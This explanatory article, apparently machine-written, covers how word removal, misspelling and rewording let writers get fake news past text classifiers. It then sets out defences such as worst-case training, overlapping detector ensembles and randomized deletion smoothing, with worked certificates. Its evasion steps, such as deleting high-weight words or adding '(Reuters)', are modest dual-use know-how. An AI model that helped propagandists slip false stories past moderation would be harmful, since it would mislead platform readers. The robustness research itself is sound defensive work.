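# Making fake-news text classifiers robust to word removal

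## How a word-based detector works and how removing words defeats it

A fake-news detector is a program that labels the text of a news item as fake or real. Online platforms use such programs to moderate users' posts, sometimes as a first filter before human review and sometimes as a fully automatic system, as Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion describe in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023). A detector that works from the text alone learns which wording tends to go with each label from articles that people have already labelled. It cannot check whether a claim is true.

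A writer who wants to get a flagged article past the detector can change the wording but keep the claim. The crudest method is word removal, in which the writer deletes words until the label changes, while preserving the message. Research on this kind of evasion began with spam filters, and much of the theory still comes from that work.

### From words to a score

The simplest detectors treat an article as a bag of words, recording which words occur in it, or how often, but not their order. They usually adjust the raw counts, most commonly with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to words that occur in few documents and less to words that occur everywhere. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, used a version of TF-IDF to audit ISOT, a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake articles. In that version, ten occurrences of a word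 count about 3.3 times as much as one, and a final scaling step stops long articles from scoring higher merely because they are long.

A linear detector holds one number, a weight, for each word in its vocabulary, and adds up:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of word i in the article (in the simplest version, 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not), wᵢ is the word's weight, and b is a constant. The detector labels the article fake if the score is above zero.

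The weights come from training. They are easiest to interpret in naive Bayes, one of six older methods that Iceland (2023) compared with neural ones in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* In naive Bayes, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in fake articles to its frequency in real ones, so a word about four times as common in fake articles has a weight of +1.4. Other linear methods, such as logistic regression, fit all the weights together, so a word's weight depends on which other words the detector can use.

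Suppose a detector scores an article on five words, with these illustrative weights: "shocking" (+1.4), "exposed" (+0.9), "video" (+0.7), "featured" (0) and "said" (−0.6). With a constant of −0.8, the sum is 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.6.

| Version of the article | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As written | 1.6 | fake |
| Without "shocking" | 0.2 | fake |
| Without "shocking" and "exposed" | −0.7 | real |

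Deleting two words gets the article past the detector. "Shocking", "exposed" and "video" are telltale words, which means their presence pushes the detector towards "fake". Deleting only one word would not have been enough, because the article's score was 1.6 and the heaviest word is worth 1.4.

The constant matters here too. An article with none of the five words scores −0.8 and gets the label "real", so deleting telltale words moves a text towards the default. Something similar seems to happen in trained detectors. Iceland looked into AdaBoost, a method that combines up to 50 rules of one word each, after training it on the headlines or short statements in three collections. When he turned to two other collections, only 12% to 26% of the titles contained any of the 50 words, yet the detectors scored fairly well. He inferred that they were labelling many titles true and that the listed words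 mostly signal fake news. (Both of the other collections hold more real news than fake, which flatters a detector with that default.)

A word with a weight of zero, like "featured", can still carry information. Its weight can be zero because another word that usually appears beside it already provides the same information. In the detector Verma trained on ISOT, "featured" and "video" both count towards fake, while "said" and the names of weekdays count towards real.

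With real detectors, the attacker is still subtracting from a sum, but the arithmetic is a little more complicated. If "shocking" occurs three times and the detector only records whether a word is present, the attacker has to delete all three. Many detectors also count pairs of neighbouring words, so one deletion removes two pairs and creates a new one. If the detector scales every article to a standard length, deleting one word slightly raises the values of the rest.

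A neural detector such as BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, turns each word into a list of numbers (768 in the standard size) that depends on the other words in the text, so no word has a fixed weight. A final layer computes the label from these numbers. Deleting one word can therefore change what all the others contribute, and an attacker generally has to find the damaging deletions by calculation or trial.

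### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Whether two deletions are easy to find depends on the attacker. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (which first appeared in 2014), had already described much the same scheme for spam filters and other classifiers, and it applies to news with few changes.

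The attacker's goal is to make the detector label a fake article "real" when it had correctly labelled the original "fake". The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled texts whose label the attack changes.

An attacker's capability is measured by the attack budget, the number of words the attacker may change in one text. Biggio and colleagues showed how to make the best use of this budget against a linear detector with known weights. The attacker goes through the vocabulary from the largest weight to the smallest, ignoring sign, removing each word that counts against the message and adding each missing word that counts in its favour, until the budget runs out. They tested this on eight linear spam filters, using a public collection of emails. Every spam message in the test got through after 30 to 50 word changes, depending on the filter. In a news article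 of ISOT's average length, about 415 words, that would be 7% to 12% of the text. But they changed the lists of word values rather than the emails themselves, so the experiment did not show whether the messages would still have made sense.

Attackers vary more in what they know about the detector. In the white-box case, the attacker has the detector's weights and can get the example article labeled real with two deletions. In the black-box case, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, so how much they learn depends heavily on what the detector returns. Logistic regression turns the scores in the example into probabilities of being fake: 83% for the original, 55% without "shocking", and 33% without "shocking" and "exposed". An attacker who sees these probabilities can tell after one deletion that the edit helped, while one who sees only labels learns much less, because the label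 is "fake" both before and after that deletion.

Przybyła and colleagues consider neither full knowledge of the detector nor complete ignorance of it realistic for a social network. Platforms seldom publish their models, but outsiders can guess the general design because everyone tends to adopt whatever works best. Their benchmark gives the attacker the likelihood score, a description of the architecture, the training data and unlimited queries, though they acknowledge that a deployed filter would normally limit queries. An attacker with no access at all can build an attack against their own detector and hope that it works on the real one. If it does, the attack is said to transfer.

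Any defence must also account for adaptive attackers, who know or probe the defence and design their attack against it. For example, an adaptive attacker might learn that three detectors vote and look for words that two of them share, whereas someone who deletes "shocking" because it sounds like clickbait is not adaptive. I would say this distinction matters more than how many words the attacker can delete, but the two interact, because ten deletions can be harmless when chosen at random and can defeat the detector when chosen well.

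The last condition is that the altered text must still convey the false message, because otherwise an attacker could fool any detector with an empty page. Przybyła and colleagues include this condition in their score, which multiplies three numbers: whether the label changed (1 or 0), how close the new text is in meaning to the old, and how close it is letter by letter. An attack that changes the label by ruining the text therefore scores close to zero. Software computes both similarity figures, so they only approximate readers' judgments.

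### Four kinds of edit

Deleting a word subtracts its weight from the detector's score and also removes its meaning from the sentence. Readers won't miss an adjective like "shocking", but if the deleted word is the noun that names the culprit, the message may be lost.

Misspelling a word has the same effect on the detector's score as deleting it. The altered string is normally missing from the detector's vocabulary, so the word's weight disappears, while a human still recognises the word. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) gives the spammer's "che4p" for "cheap" as an example, and *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* (Koenders, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives "b4r4ck" for "Barack". However, the misspelled text looks odd, and a filter that corrects spelling before counting words could undo the edit.

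Synonym replacement exchanges one weight for another. If "startling" has a weight of +0.3, substituting it for "shocking" lowers the example's score from 1.6 to 0.5, whereas deleting "shocking" would lower it to 0.2. The attacker gains less per word but keeps a complete sentence. Przybyła and colleagues give the example of a false alarm about radioactive dust "approaching" from the Mediterranean, which is just as alarming when "approaching" is replaced with "coming".

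Full rewriting changes so much of a text at once that a limit on the number of words changed means little. Either a person or a language model can do the rewriting. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had both rewrite deceptive statements to get them past a deception classifier. Synonym replacement and full rewriting are both forms of rewording, and a defence against word deletion may not work against either.

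Research tools tend to misspell or reword text rather than remove words. Koenders and colleagues ran ten ready-made attacks on neural detectors, and only one of them deletes whole words. It starts with the least important words, whereas a propagandist would start with the most important. Much of the evidence on neural detectors therefore concerns misspelling and rewording, and is only indirectly relevant to word removal.

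### Why the label follows style and source

Telltale words are easier to delete because most of them do not carry the false claim, a result of how people build the training collections. In ISOT, all 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. An obvious first edit to fool a detector trained on the raw text would be to add "(Reuters)" at the top of a fake article.

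Verma removed the agency's name, duplicate articles and topic labels, but a logistic regression still reached an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles flagged; 1 is perfect). The remaining differences were in house style. Reuters reporters write "said" and name the weekday, while the flagged websites embed videos and credit their pictures. ISOT contains no false Reuters stories, so training on it cannot separate a rule about truth from a rule about the publisher. The classifier learns the publisher's style because that is much easier to learn.

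To test whether the ISOT-trained detectors were responding to truth, Verma ran them on LIAR, a collection of short political statements checked by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Given one false and one true statement, they ranked the false one as more suspect 54% to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. All of them were less accurate than a rule that always answers "real". LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT texts average 415, so length may explain some of the drop, but the drop is large. DistilBERT, a smaller neural relative of BERT, beat the linear detectors on ISOT but did about as badly on LIAR. Iceland, working with five collections, found that neural detectors usually fell to near chance on collections they had not trained on, while some older methods held up better.

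*An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models* (2022) assumes that an ideal detector would judge a text's claims against the facts. Detectors trained on collections like ISOT are far from this ideal. They may pass an unedited false story written in sober news-agency prose and flag a true one written like a tabloid. Making such a detector robust to word removal makes its response to style harder to defeat, but doesn't make it better at judging truth. The added robustness may still be useful, since propagandists lose something if they have to give up the tabloid style.

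### The proposed defence

An ensemble is a group of detectors that label an article together, usually by majority vote, in which the label chosen by the most detectors wins. The vote margin is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's. Ensembles are common in machine learning. The random forest in Iceland's comparison, for example, is a vote of 100 decision trees, each built with random subsets of the words. It reached 93% accuracy on ISOT headlines but did poorly on collections it had not trained on, so voting alone does not remove the dependence on style.

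To limit the effect of deleted words, the defence trains several detectors on overlapping subsets of the vocabulary and has them vote. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) suggested a similar design for spam, with filters that took turns at random instead of voting, on the grounds that a few words are often enough for a good filter and one vocabulary can therefore supply several. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes a related design that trains one model and has it label many random selections of the article's words. In the running example, a second detector trained without "shocking" and "exposed" would have to rely on other words, perhaps "featured", so deleting those two words would not change its vote. The mathematical bounds on such ensembles start from the fact that deleting a word can change only the votes of members that use it.

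This defence can fail in two ways. First, the remaining words may reveal too little, so that the members without the strong words are poor detectors even before an attack. This looks unlikely on ISOT, where Verma dropped the thousand strongest words from the vocabulary and still got an F1 of 0.93. Second, the members may still rely on the same few words, in which case a well-informed attacker can defeat them together. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (2019) warns that a strong adversary can learn which features to corrupt when the subsets are random. The defence therefore depends on whether removing a few words disables one detector or most of them, which has to be established for each collection, ensemble and kind of attacker.

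## Theory of spreading evidence over words and overlapping detectors

The example article got past the detector after two deletions because "shocking" and "exposed" supplied 2.3 of the 3.0 points towards "fake". Spreading the same evidence over more words would force the attacker to delete more of them. A designer can do this by evening out the weights within one detector or by dividing the words among several detectors that vote.

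### Training one detector for the worst deletions

The FDROP method, from Globerson and Roweis's *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), treats training as a game between a linear detector and an opponent who deletes words. In each training text, the opponent removes the K words that most help the correct label. The training program looks for the weights that work best after those deletions.

It modifies the support vector machine (SVM), a standard way of fitting a linear detector. Let y be +1 for a fake article and −1 for a real one. An SVM charges each training text a loss of

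max(0, 1 − y × score)

so a text costs nothing once its score is at least 1 on the correct side of zero. FDROP charges

max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions to the correct label in that text. (The contribution of word j is y × wⱼ × xⱼ.) Training then minimises

½ Σ wⱼ² + C × (the sum of these losses over all training texts)

where the constant C sets how much the losses matter compared with the size of the weights. Searching every combination of K words would be hopeless, but with a linear detector the opponent only has to sort the contributions and take the top K. Globerson and Roweis used this to turn the whole game into a quadratic program, a type of problem that ordinary optimisation software can solve.

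The weights even out because s cancels the K strongest words in each text. In the example article with K = 2, the score is −0.7 after the opponent removes "shocking" and "exposed", and it would still be −0.7 if the weight of "shocking" were 5 instead of 1.4. Since increasing the weight of an already strong word doesn't improve the score, the training program has to put weight on backups such as "featured".

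The table compares the original weights with a more even set I chose by hand as an illustration. "Said" (−0.6) and the constant (−0.8) are the same in both.

| | Original weights | Evened weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "shocking" | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| "exposed" | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| "video" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "featured" | 0 | 0.75 |
| Score as written | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| After the best single deletion | 0.2 | 0.8 |
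| After the best two | −0.7 | 0.05 |
| After the best three | −1.4 | −0.7 |

An attacker must now delete three words instead of two to evade detection. Both detectors score this article 1.6, so an ordinary SVM's loss is zero for both. With K = 2, FDROP's loss is 1.7 for the original detector and 0.95 for the evened one. The ½ Σ wⱼ² term, which ordinary SVMs also have, is smaller for the evened weights too, but it does not depend on how many words an attacker might delete.

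The gain is only one extra deletion because the article has only four telltale words. If no weight is larger than c, the attacker needs at least score ÷ c deletions. Thirty telltale words worth 0.1 each would also add up to 3.0, and the attacker would then need 16 deletions to escape, but the article would have to contain all thirty words.

FDROP assumes that words like "said" may also be deleted from real articles. This is more pessimistic than a news platform needs, since few writers want a true story flagged. Globerson and Roweis also considered a weaker opponent who must delete the same K words from every text, like a propaganda site that stops using a fixed list of words. But training against this opponent is harder, and they found no efficient method except when K is very small. FDROP was practical for about a thousand texts and a thousand words, far short of the 45,000 articles in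 ISOT.

FDROP was tested on handwritten digits and on two collections of email, with only 50 training emails each time. On a public spam collection with 57 terms, it made fewer errors than an SVM even before any deletions. On one author's email, with 185 terms, it did better than the SVM up to about 20 deletions, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. The test deletions were random, so the experiments did not include the opponent that FDROP trains against.

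Dekel and Shamir (2008) did include something close to it in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*. Their methods put a hard cap on every weight, which connects directly to the score ÷ c rule. They argued that the usual penalty on squared weights can still leave most of the weight on a few excellent features, and that methods that favour a short list of features are even easier to attack.

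They compared an SVM with their method on 1,000 artificial examples with 20 ordinary features. They flipped 20% of the labels as noise and added two features that copied the label. With one copy deleted at test time, both methods made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error rose to 48%, close to guessing, while their method's was 22%, near the best possible. The SVM had put essentially all its weight on the two copied features. A detector trained on raw ISOT could easily do the same with the word "Reuters".

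They then ran a greedy attack that deleted the most valuable features of each test example, on spam and on digits. Both of their methods made fewer errors than the SVM. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) compared five linear classifiers and found similarly that the one that penalises only the largest weight held up best against attacks that change few features, while the ordinary SVM did better against attacks that change many features slightly. Word removal is the first kind of attack.

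### Training on random deletions

A simpler approach is to delete words at random during training. van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, remove each feature with probability q and scale up the survivors so that the score stays the same on average. Instead of producing thousands of damaged copies of each text, they calculate the average loss over all possible deletions. For squared error it is

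(score − y)² + (q ÷ (1 − q)) × Σ wⱼ²xⱼ²

The second term penalizes reliance on heavily weighted words. With q = ½, it is 3.6 for the original weights of the example and 2.6 for the evened weights. So random deletion also spreads the evidence, because each weak word needs some weight in case it survives when the strong words are deleted.

On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, this training cut the error of three standard methods by 40%, 47% and 60% when half the pixels were missing from the test images. The best of the three, a logistic regression, beat FDROP at every level of deletion. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, got a similar result with an SVM, which beat FDROP once more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

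Van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that preparing for the average case is better than preparing for the worst, and Chen and colleagues called the worst case unlikely in practice. I don't think this applies to propagandists, because both experiments made random deletions in the test, as in training. The researchers also tuned their methods on images with the same share of pixels missing as in the test, so the training matched the test almost perfectly. In a 415-word article where "shocking" and "exposed" each occur once, a writer who knows the classifier's weights would delete both words every time, while two random deletions would remove both about once in 86,000 tries.

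Another reason for caution about the ranking is that Dekel and Shamir's own worst-case method clearly beat FDROP on the random-deletion test that Globerson and Roweis had used. FDROP's weakness may therefore come from its particular penalty on the weights rather than from training for the worst case. None of these experiments compared random-deletion training with worst-case training against an attacker who chooses the deletions, which is the comparison a news platform would need.

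Training a detector with random word deletion need not make it any worse on unedited articles. On Amazon product reviews, van der Maaten and colleagues got their best results when they deleted 80% to 90% of the word features during training, and the error on complete reviews fell by up to 22%.

### From one detector to a vote

For a linear detector that records only which words are present, we can calculate exactly how many deletions an article can withstand by subtracting the words' contributions from the score, largest first, as in the table. This doesn't require an ensemble, but it works only because the score is a plain sum, so it fails for a neural detector.

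Voting gives a guarantee that does not depend on how the detectors work internally. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted by an Adversary* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) analyses ensembles in which each detector uses only some of the features. The attacker may change up to l features in each example to any values. The paper calls a detector corrupt if it uses at least one changed feature, and assumes the worst case, in which a corrupt detector votes for whichever wrong label has the most votes.

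A corrupt detector can reduce the vote margin by at most 2, since the correct label loses a vote and the wrong one gains it. Suppose nine detectors vote 8 to 1 that an article is fake, a margin of 7. If an attacker corrupts three of the eight, the vote becomes 5 to 4 and the label stands. Corrupting a fourth makes it 4 to 5, and the label changes. In general, the label is safe as long as the margin is more than twice the number of corrupt detectors.

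Theorem 1 uses this to bound the error rate of the whole ensemble. Suppose an attacker can corrupt at most c detectors on any one text. Let s be the share of m unedited test texts in which the correct label loses or wins by at most 2c votes. The error rate under attack is then at most s + ε, except with probability at most exp(−2mε²). For example, if s is 8% on 1,000 test articles, setting ε = 0.05 bounds the error rate under attack at 13%, with less than a 1% chance that an unlucky sample made this bound too low.

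An ensemble's vote margins can put an upper limit on its error rate under attack without anyone having to carry out the attack. Mesterharm and colleagues give an example with 25 detectors that decide whether a printed character is italic. The ensemble misclassified about 6% of 5,248 clean test images, and the vote margins showed that corrupting five features could raise the error rate to at most 10%.

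But the test texts must come from the same source as the texts under attack. A bound calculated on ISOT applies to ISOT-like articles. It would not have predicted the drop to near-chance ranking that Verma found on PolitiFact's statements, where there was no attacker.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, used the same counting to give each example its own certificate, a proof that changing up to a stated number of features cannot alter the label. Their detectors use separate groups of features, and the certified number is half the vote margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. The certificate holds even if the attacker also tampered with those same features in the training data. On a weather dataset, the median certificate covered four features, compared with one for the best earlier method. They show that the guarantee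 cannot be improved if changing one feature is always enough to flip a detector. Their datasets were images and tables of measurements, so the figures are weak evidence about news.

### How much overlap adds

How many detectors a given number of deletions can corrupt depends on how the designer distributes the words among them. Let n be the number of words and k the number each detector uses. Mesterharm and colleagues analysed four schemes for distributing the words.

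When the groups are disjoint, each word belongs to exactly one detector, so each deletion corrupts at most one detector. For example, 100 words split into groups of ten give ten detectors. Four deletions leave at least six of them uncorrupted, which is still a majority, but a fifth can leave the vote tied.

At the other extreme, the designer could train a detector on every possible set of k words. Each word then belongs to many detectors, which looks worse, but the deletions overlap in their effects: a second deletion partly hits detectors that the first has already corrupted. The share of corrupt detectors after l deletions is

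1 − (n−k)/n × (n−k−1)/(n−1) × … × (n−k−l+1)/(n−l+1)

For 100 words and ten per detector:

| Deletions | Disjoint groups, corrupt at worst | All 10-word subsets, corrupt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% |
| 3 | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 40% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 42% |
| 6 | 60% | 48% |
| 7 | 70% | 53% |

Most detectors in the overlapping ensemble stay clean through six deletions, but not through seven. This is the theoretical case for overlap, and it assumes that every clean detector votes correctly.

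Theorem 2 shows that no other scheme with at least k words per detector can do better. The proof also gives an attack. After i words have been deleted, the detectors that are still clean use only the remaining n − i words, so at least one of those words appears in at least a fraction k/(n − i) of them. The attacker deletes that word and repeats.

Overlap improves the guarantee by a factor of at most about 1.4, however large the vocabulary. When the vocabulary size n is much larger than the number of words per detector k, disjoint groups keep a clean majority up to about 0.5 × n/k deletions, while using all subsets of k words keeps one up to about 0.69 × n/k (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). Halving k helps more, because it doubles the guarantee under either scheme.

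One hundred words have about 17 trillion subsets of ten, too many to train a detector on each. The random subspace method, which Tin Kam Ho introduced in 1998, instead trains a manageable number of detectors on randomly chosen subsets. For any six words picked in advance, 48% of the detectors are still corrupt on average. But some words land in unusually many subsets by chance, which is why Mesterharm and colleagues recommend other schemes against strong adversaries.

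A rough calculation suggests that uneven word use greatly weakens an ensemble of random detectors. With 500 detectors of ten words each, a word appears in 50 of them on average, but the most common word will typically appear in about 67. An attacker who always deletes the word used by the most detectors not yet corrupted would corrupt roughly 53% of the ensemble in five deletions. The ensemble is then no more robust than ten disjoint detectors, despite using fifty times as many models. Restoring the guarantee against six deletions takes far more detectors. With 25,000, the chance that some set of six words affects at least half of them is below 2%.

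The modulus scheme creates overlapping detectors without choosing their words at random. The designer numbers the words, picks a starting pattern, and shifts it by one to get each new detector, going back to zero after the last word. With ten words and the pattern 0, 4, 8, the next detectors use 1, 5, 9 and then 2, 6, 0. Once all ten detectors are built, every word appears in exactly three of them, so deleting any one word affects the same number of detectors. As with disjoint groups, l deletions corrupt at most a share lk/n of the detectors, where n is the number of words and k is the number per detector. But the designer can build more detectors from the same words. With 100 words and ten per detector, the scheme can give 100 voting detectors instead of ten.

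All these figures assume that clean detectors never make mistakes, which is optimistic for a detector that reads only ten words. The next table drops that assumption. It starts from the share of detectors that label the article correctly before the attack and assumes the attacker corrupts only those, again with 100 words and ten per detector.

| Correct votes before the attack | Deletions withstood, disjoint groups | Deletions withstood, all subsets |
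| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 70% | 1 | 2 |

When the detectors make ordinary mistakes, full overlap lets the classifier withstand one more deletion. Based on this theory alone, I would put more effort into making the individual detectors accurate than into designing the overlap.

### How the assumptions fit news articles

The voting analysis overstates the damage one deletion does. Mesterharm and colleagues assume that any corrupt detector votes wrongly, which is reasonable when an attacker can set a feature to a million, but deleting a word only removes that word's contribution. A detector that finds three telltale words may well still vote "fake" after losing one of them, so a real ensemble could survive more deletions than the theorems guarantee.

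However, the analysis counts words in the vocabulary, while the attacker only has to remove words in the article. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 words and the article contains four telltale ones. A detector that covers none of the four will normally output its default, "real". With ten disjoint detectors, at most four cover a telltale word, so the ensemble misclassifies the article before the attacker deletes anything. Using all 10-word subsets does no better, since only 35% of them contain at least one of the four.

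Larger overlapping detectors give protection that the worst-case theorems don't capture. If each detector reads 50 of the 100 words, 94% of all possible detectors read at least one of the four telltale words. After two of those words are deleted, 75% still do, and a third deletion reduces the share to half. The worst-case count nevertheless gives these detectors no protection, because a single deletion corrupts half of them. To benefit from the overlap, each detector must vote "fake" when it reads just one telltale word, which risks misclassifying real articles, since many of them contain words like "video".

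News articles contain only a small part of any vocabulary, and overlap lets many detectors use the few telltale words that do appear. This seems to me a better argument for overlap than the improvement from four deletions to six. Mesterharm and colleagues left the effect of sparse data for later work.

The theorems also express tolerance as a number of changed features, and deleting one word can change several. If the features include both single words and word pairs, deleting "shocking" from "this shocking video" changes four: the word itself, the two pairs containing it, and the new pair "this video". If these belong to four different detectors, that one deletion uses up the ten disjoint detectors' tolerance of four features. Replacing a word with a synonym changes at least two features, the old word and the new one, so the same tolerance allows at most two replacements.

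Mesterharm and colleagues advise putting related features in the same detector. This is hard to do once word pairs have been formed, because each word belongs to many pairs. Dividing up the words first is easier. Each detector then gets a text containing only its own words, and its pairs are formed from that text, so deleting any other word leaves its input unchanged. The same precaution is essential with neural networks like BERT. If the network reads the whole article and its output numbers are then divided among the detectors, every detector depends on every word, and one deletion can corrupt them all. Methods that delete random words at prediction time avoid this by shortening the text before the network reads it.

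Increasing k, the number of words each detector uses, makes each detector more accurate but reduces the number of deletions the ensemble can withstand. Mesterharm and colleagues suggest trying several values of k on validation data and choosing the one with the lowest worst-case error.

For some tasks, no value of k works. One example is a label that is positive only when three particular features are all present, where no other feature carries any information about the label. A detector that lacks one of the three cannot get the answer right, so more than half the detectors must include all three. With 1,000 features, each detector then has to use more than 793 of them, so deleting one feature corrupts 79% of the ensemble.

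A news story might be false only because it combines a certain minister, a certain crime and a certain date, each of which could appear in many true stories. A vote among detectors with small vocabularies cannot catch such a story. It can exploit the redundancy in house style, where many words each give a clue to the publisher. The defence therefore suits existing detectors, which mostly recognise style, much better than it would suit a detector that checked claims.

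### The experiments behind the voting theory

Mesterharm and colleagues tested disjoint groups and random subsets on eight datasets. Three recorded the electromagnetic emissions of small devices, and the task was to tell what the device was doing. The others covered printed characters, network attacks, indoor location, census records and forest types. None was a text dataset. They had between 54 and 1,024 features, while a news vocabulary has many thousands of words.

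Each voter was a random forest, and the baseline was a single random forest trained on all the features. A random forest draws a new random subset of the features at every branching point, so one strong feature can still end up in most of its trees.

The results depended heavily on the dataset. On the emissions of an Arduino circuit board, the single forest got nearly half its predictions wrong as the number of changed features approached 35. Disjoint groups did much better, and 500 random subsets did best. On the network attacks, the ensembles withstood roughly twice as many changed features as the single forest, but their accuracy fell quickly after 20. On the census records, adding groups reduced accuracy on clean data so quickly that the best disjoint ensemble had only three detectors, so two well-chosen changes could mislead two detectors, which would outvote the third. On forest types,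 the ensembles helped only against one or two changed features. With more changes, every method did worse than always guessing the most common type.

The pattern fits the theory reasonably well, since the ensembles did best where many features carried the same information. The emissions data, for example, contain harmonics that repeat a signal at several frequencies. Finding out how much such redundancy a news collection has requires measurements on news.

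The attacker in these experiments was deliberately weak. It picked features at random, favouring those that were informative about the label, and moved each to an extreme value on the far side of its average. It used no knowledge of the detectors or of how the designer had divided the features. Random subsets did better than disjoint groups on several datasets, but they should look good against this kind of attacker. The calculated worst-case limits for these methods were much worse than the measured errors. For random subsets, those limits were averages over possible draws, so they don't cover an attacker who knows the actual draw.

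They had not yet finished evaluating the modulus scheme and reported no results for it. They also did not test plain deletion in sparse data, which is equivalent to word removal. For news articles, the theory therefore gives a sound way to count votes and a reason to expect some benefit from overlap, but the size of that benefit against an adaptive attacker was still untested.

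## Guarantees from voting over randomly shortened copies of a text

Counting corrupt detectors understates how many deletions a vote can survive. Randomized deletion smoothing gives a better guarantee and needs only one trained model. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for malware detection, and later work from the same University of Melbourne group applied it to text, including unreliable news.

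### One model reading many fragments

The designer first sets a deletion probability p, say 0.9. To label an article, the program then does the following:

1. It copies the article and deletes each word with probability p, independently of the others. The surviving words stay in order.
2. It runs the model on what is left and records the label.
3. It repeats this for many copies and gives the article the most common label.

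With p = 0.9, a copy of a 415-word article keeps about 42 words, and two copies share about four words. Each word appears in about a tenth of the copies. Classifying the copies is therefore like running several detectors on different, overlapping subsets of the words, except that a single model classifies every copy and the program draws new subsets for each article.

A model trained on whole articles usually does badly on such fragments, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs on randomly shortened inputs. This is much like the random-deletion training described earlier, except that words are also deleted when the detector is in use.

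Voting over fragments doesn't add any evidence. At p = 0.9, only 34% of the copies of the running example keep any of its four telltale words, so the method would normally miss that article even if no attacker had edited it. The method needs fake articles that can be recognized from almost any handful of their words.

### The guarantee against deletions

When an attacker deletes r words from a fake article, a share p^r of all possible copies of the original already lacks those words. These copies have the same distribution as copies of the edited article, since each of the other words still survives with probability 1 − p. The vote on the edited article is therefore the vote within this group of the original's copies.

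Let μ be the share of the original's copies that the model labels "fake". In the worst case, all the "real" votes, a share 1 − μ, fall inside the group that lacks the r words. They then make up (1 − μ) ÷ p^r of that group. The label "fake" stands as long as this is less than half, which means

μ > 1 − p^r ÷ 2

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the label withstands 21 deletions. After 21 deletions, the group contains 10.9% of the original copies, and "real" votes can make up at most 46% of it. A 22nd deletion shrinks the group to 9.8% of the original copies, and "real" votes could then make up 51% of it.

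The formula in *RS-Del* also gives 21, because log(0.05 ÷ 0.5) ÷ log 0.9 is 21.9, which is rounded down. *RS-Del* lists this formula in the row for insertions because its table counts the edits that turn the altered text back into the certified one. The only thing the proof assumes about the model is its vote share on the original text, so the guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker who has the model's weights, the source of randomness and unlimited computing power.

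The counting argument from the previous section would guarantee robustness to only five deletions for the same vote. The difference comes from using one model throughout. A fragment of the edited article is also a possible fragment of the original, and the model gives it the same label in both cases.

In practice μ has to be estimated, because a 415-word article has about 10^125 possible copies. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), the version for text, used 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate its vote share, then replaced the estimate with a 95% lower confidence bound. If the classifier labels 3,800 of the 4,000 copies "fake", the bound is about 94.4%, and the guarantee drops from 21 deletions to 20. Even 4,000 unanimous votes only support a share of about 99.93%, which limits the guarantee to 61 deletions.

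The platform must also sample shortened copies when it labels the edited article. After 21 deletions, the true share classified as "fake" could be as low as 54%. At that share, a vote of 1,000 copies would still give the right label more than 99% of the time, but a vote of 100 copies would fail about one time in five.

### Insertions and replacements

Insertions are harder to guard against because the original vote included no fragments with the new words. If the attacker adds r words, a share p^r of the new copies contain none of them, and the model could label all the others "real". The label "fake" is then safe only if μ × p^r is above one half.

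Replacing words is slightly worse for the defender because it both removes words and adds new ones. The original and edited texts share only the shortened copies that lack every changed word, and some of those may already have been "real" votes. The label stays the same as long as p^r − (1 − μ) is above one half. *RS-Del* proves that this bound also covers any mixture of r deletions, insertions and replacements.

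For p = 0.9, and leaving out sampling error, the three guarantees are:

| Copies labelled "fake" | Deletions only | Insertions only | Any mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| 95% | 21 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 37 | 6 | 6 |

At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee robustness to more than six inserted words, because with seven, most copies contain at least one of them. A higher deletion rate raises this limit to 13 words at p = 0.95 and 68 at p = 0.99, provided the model can still classify such short fragments.

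Misspelling a word counts as replacing it, so if a writer turns "shocking" into "sh0cking", the guarantee of five edits applies, not the one of 21.

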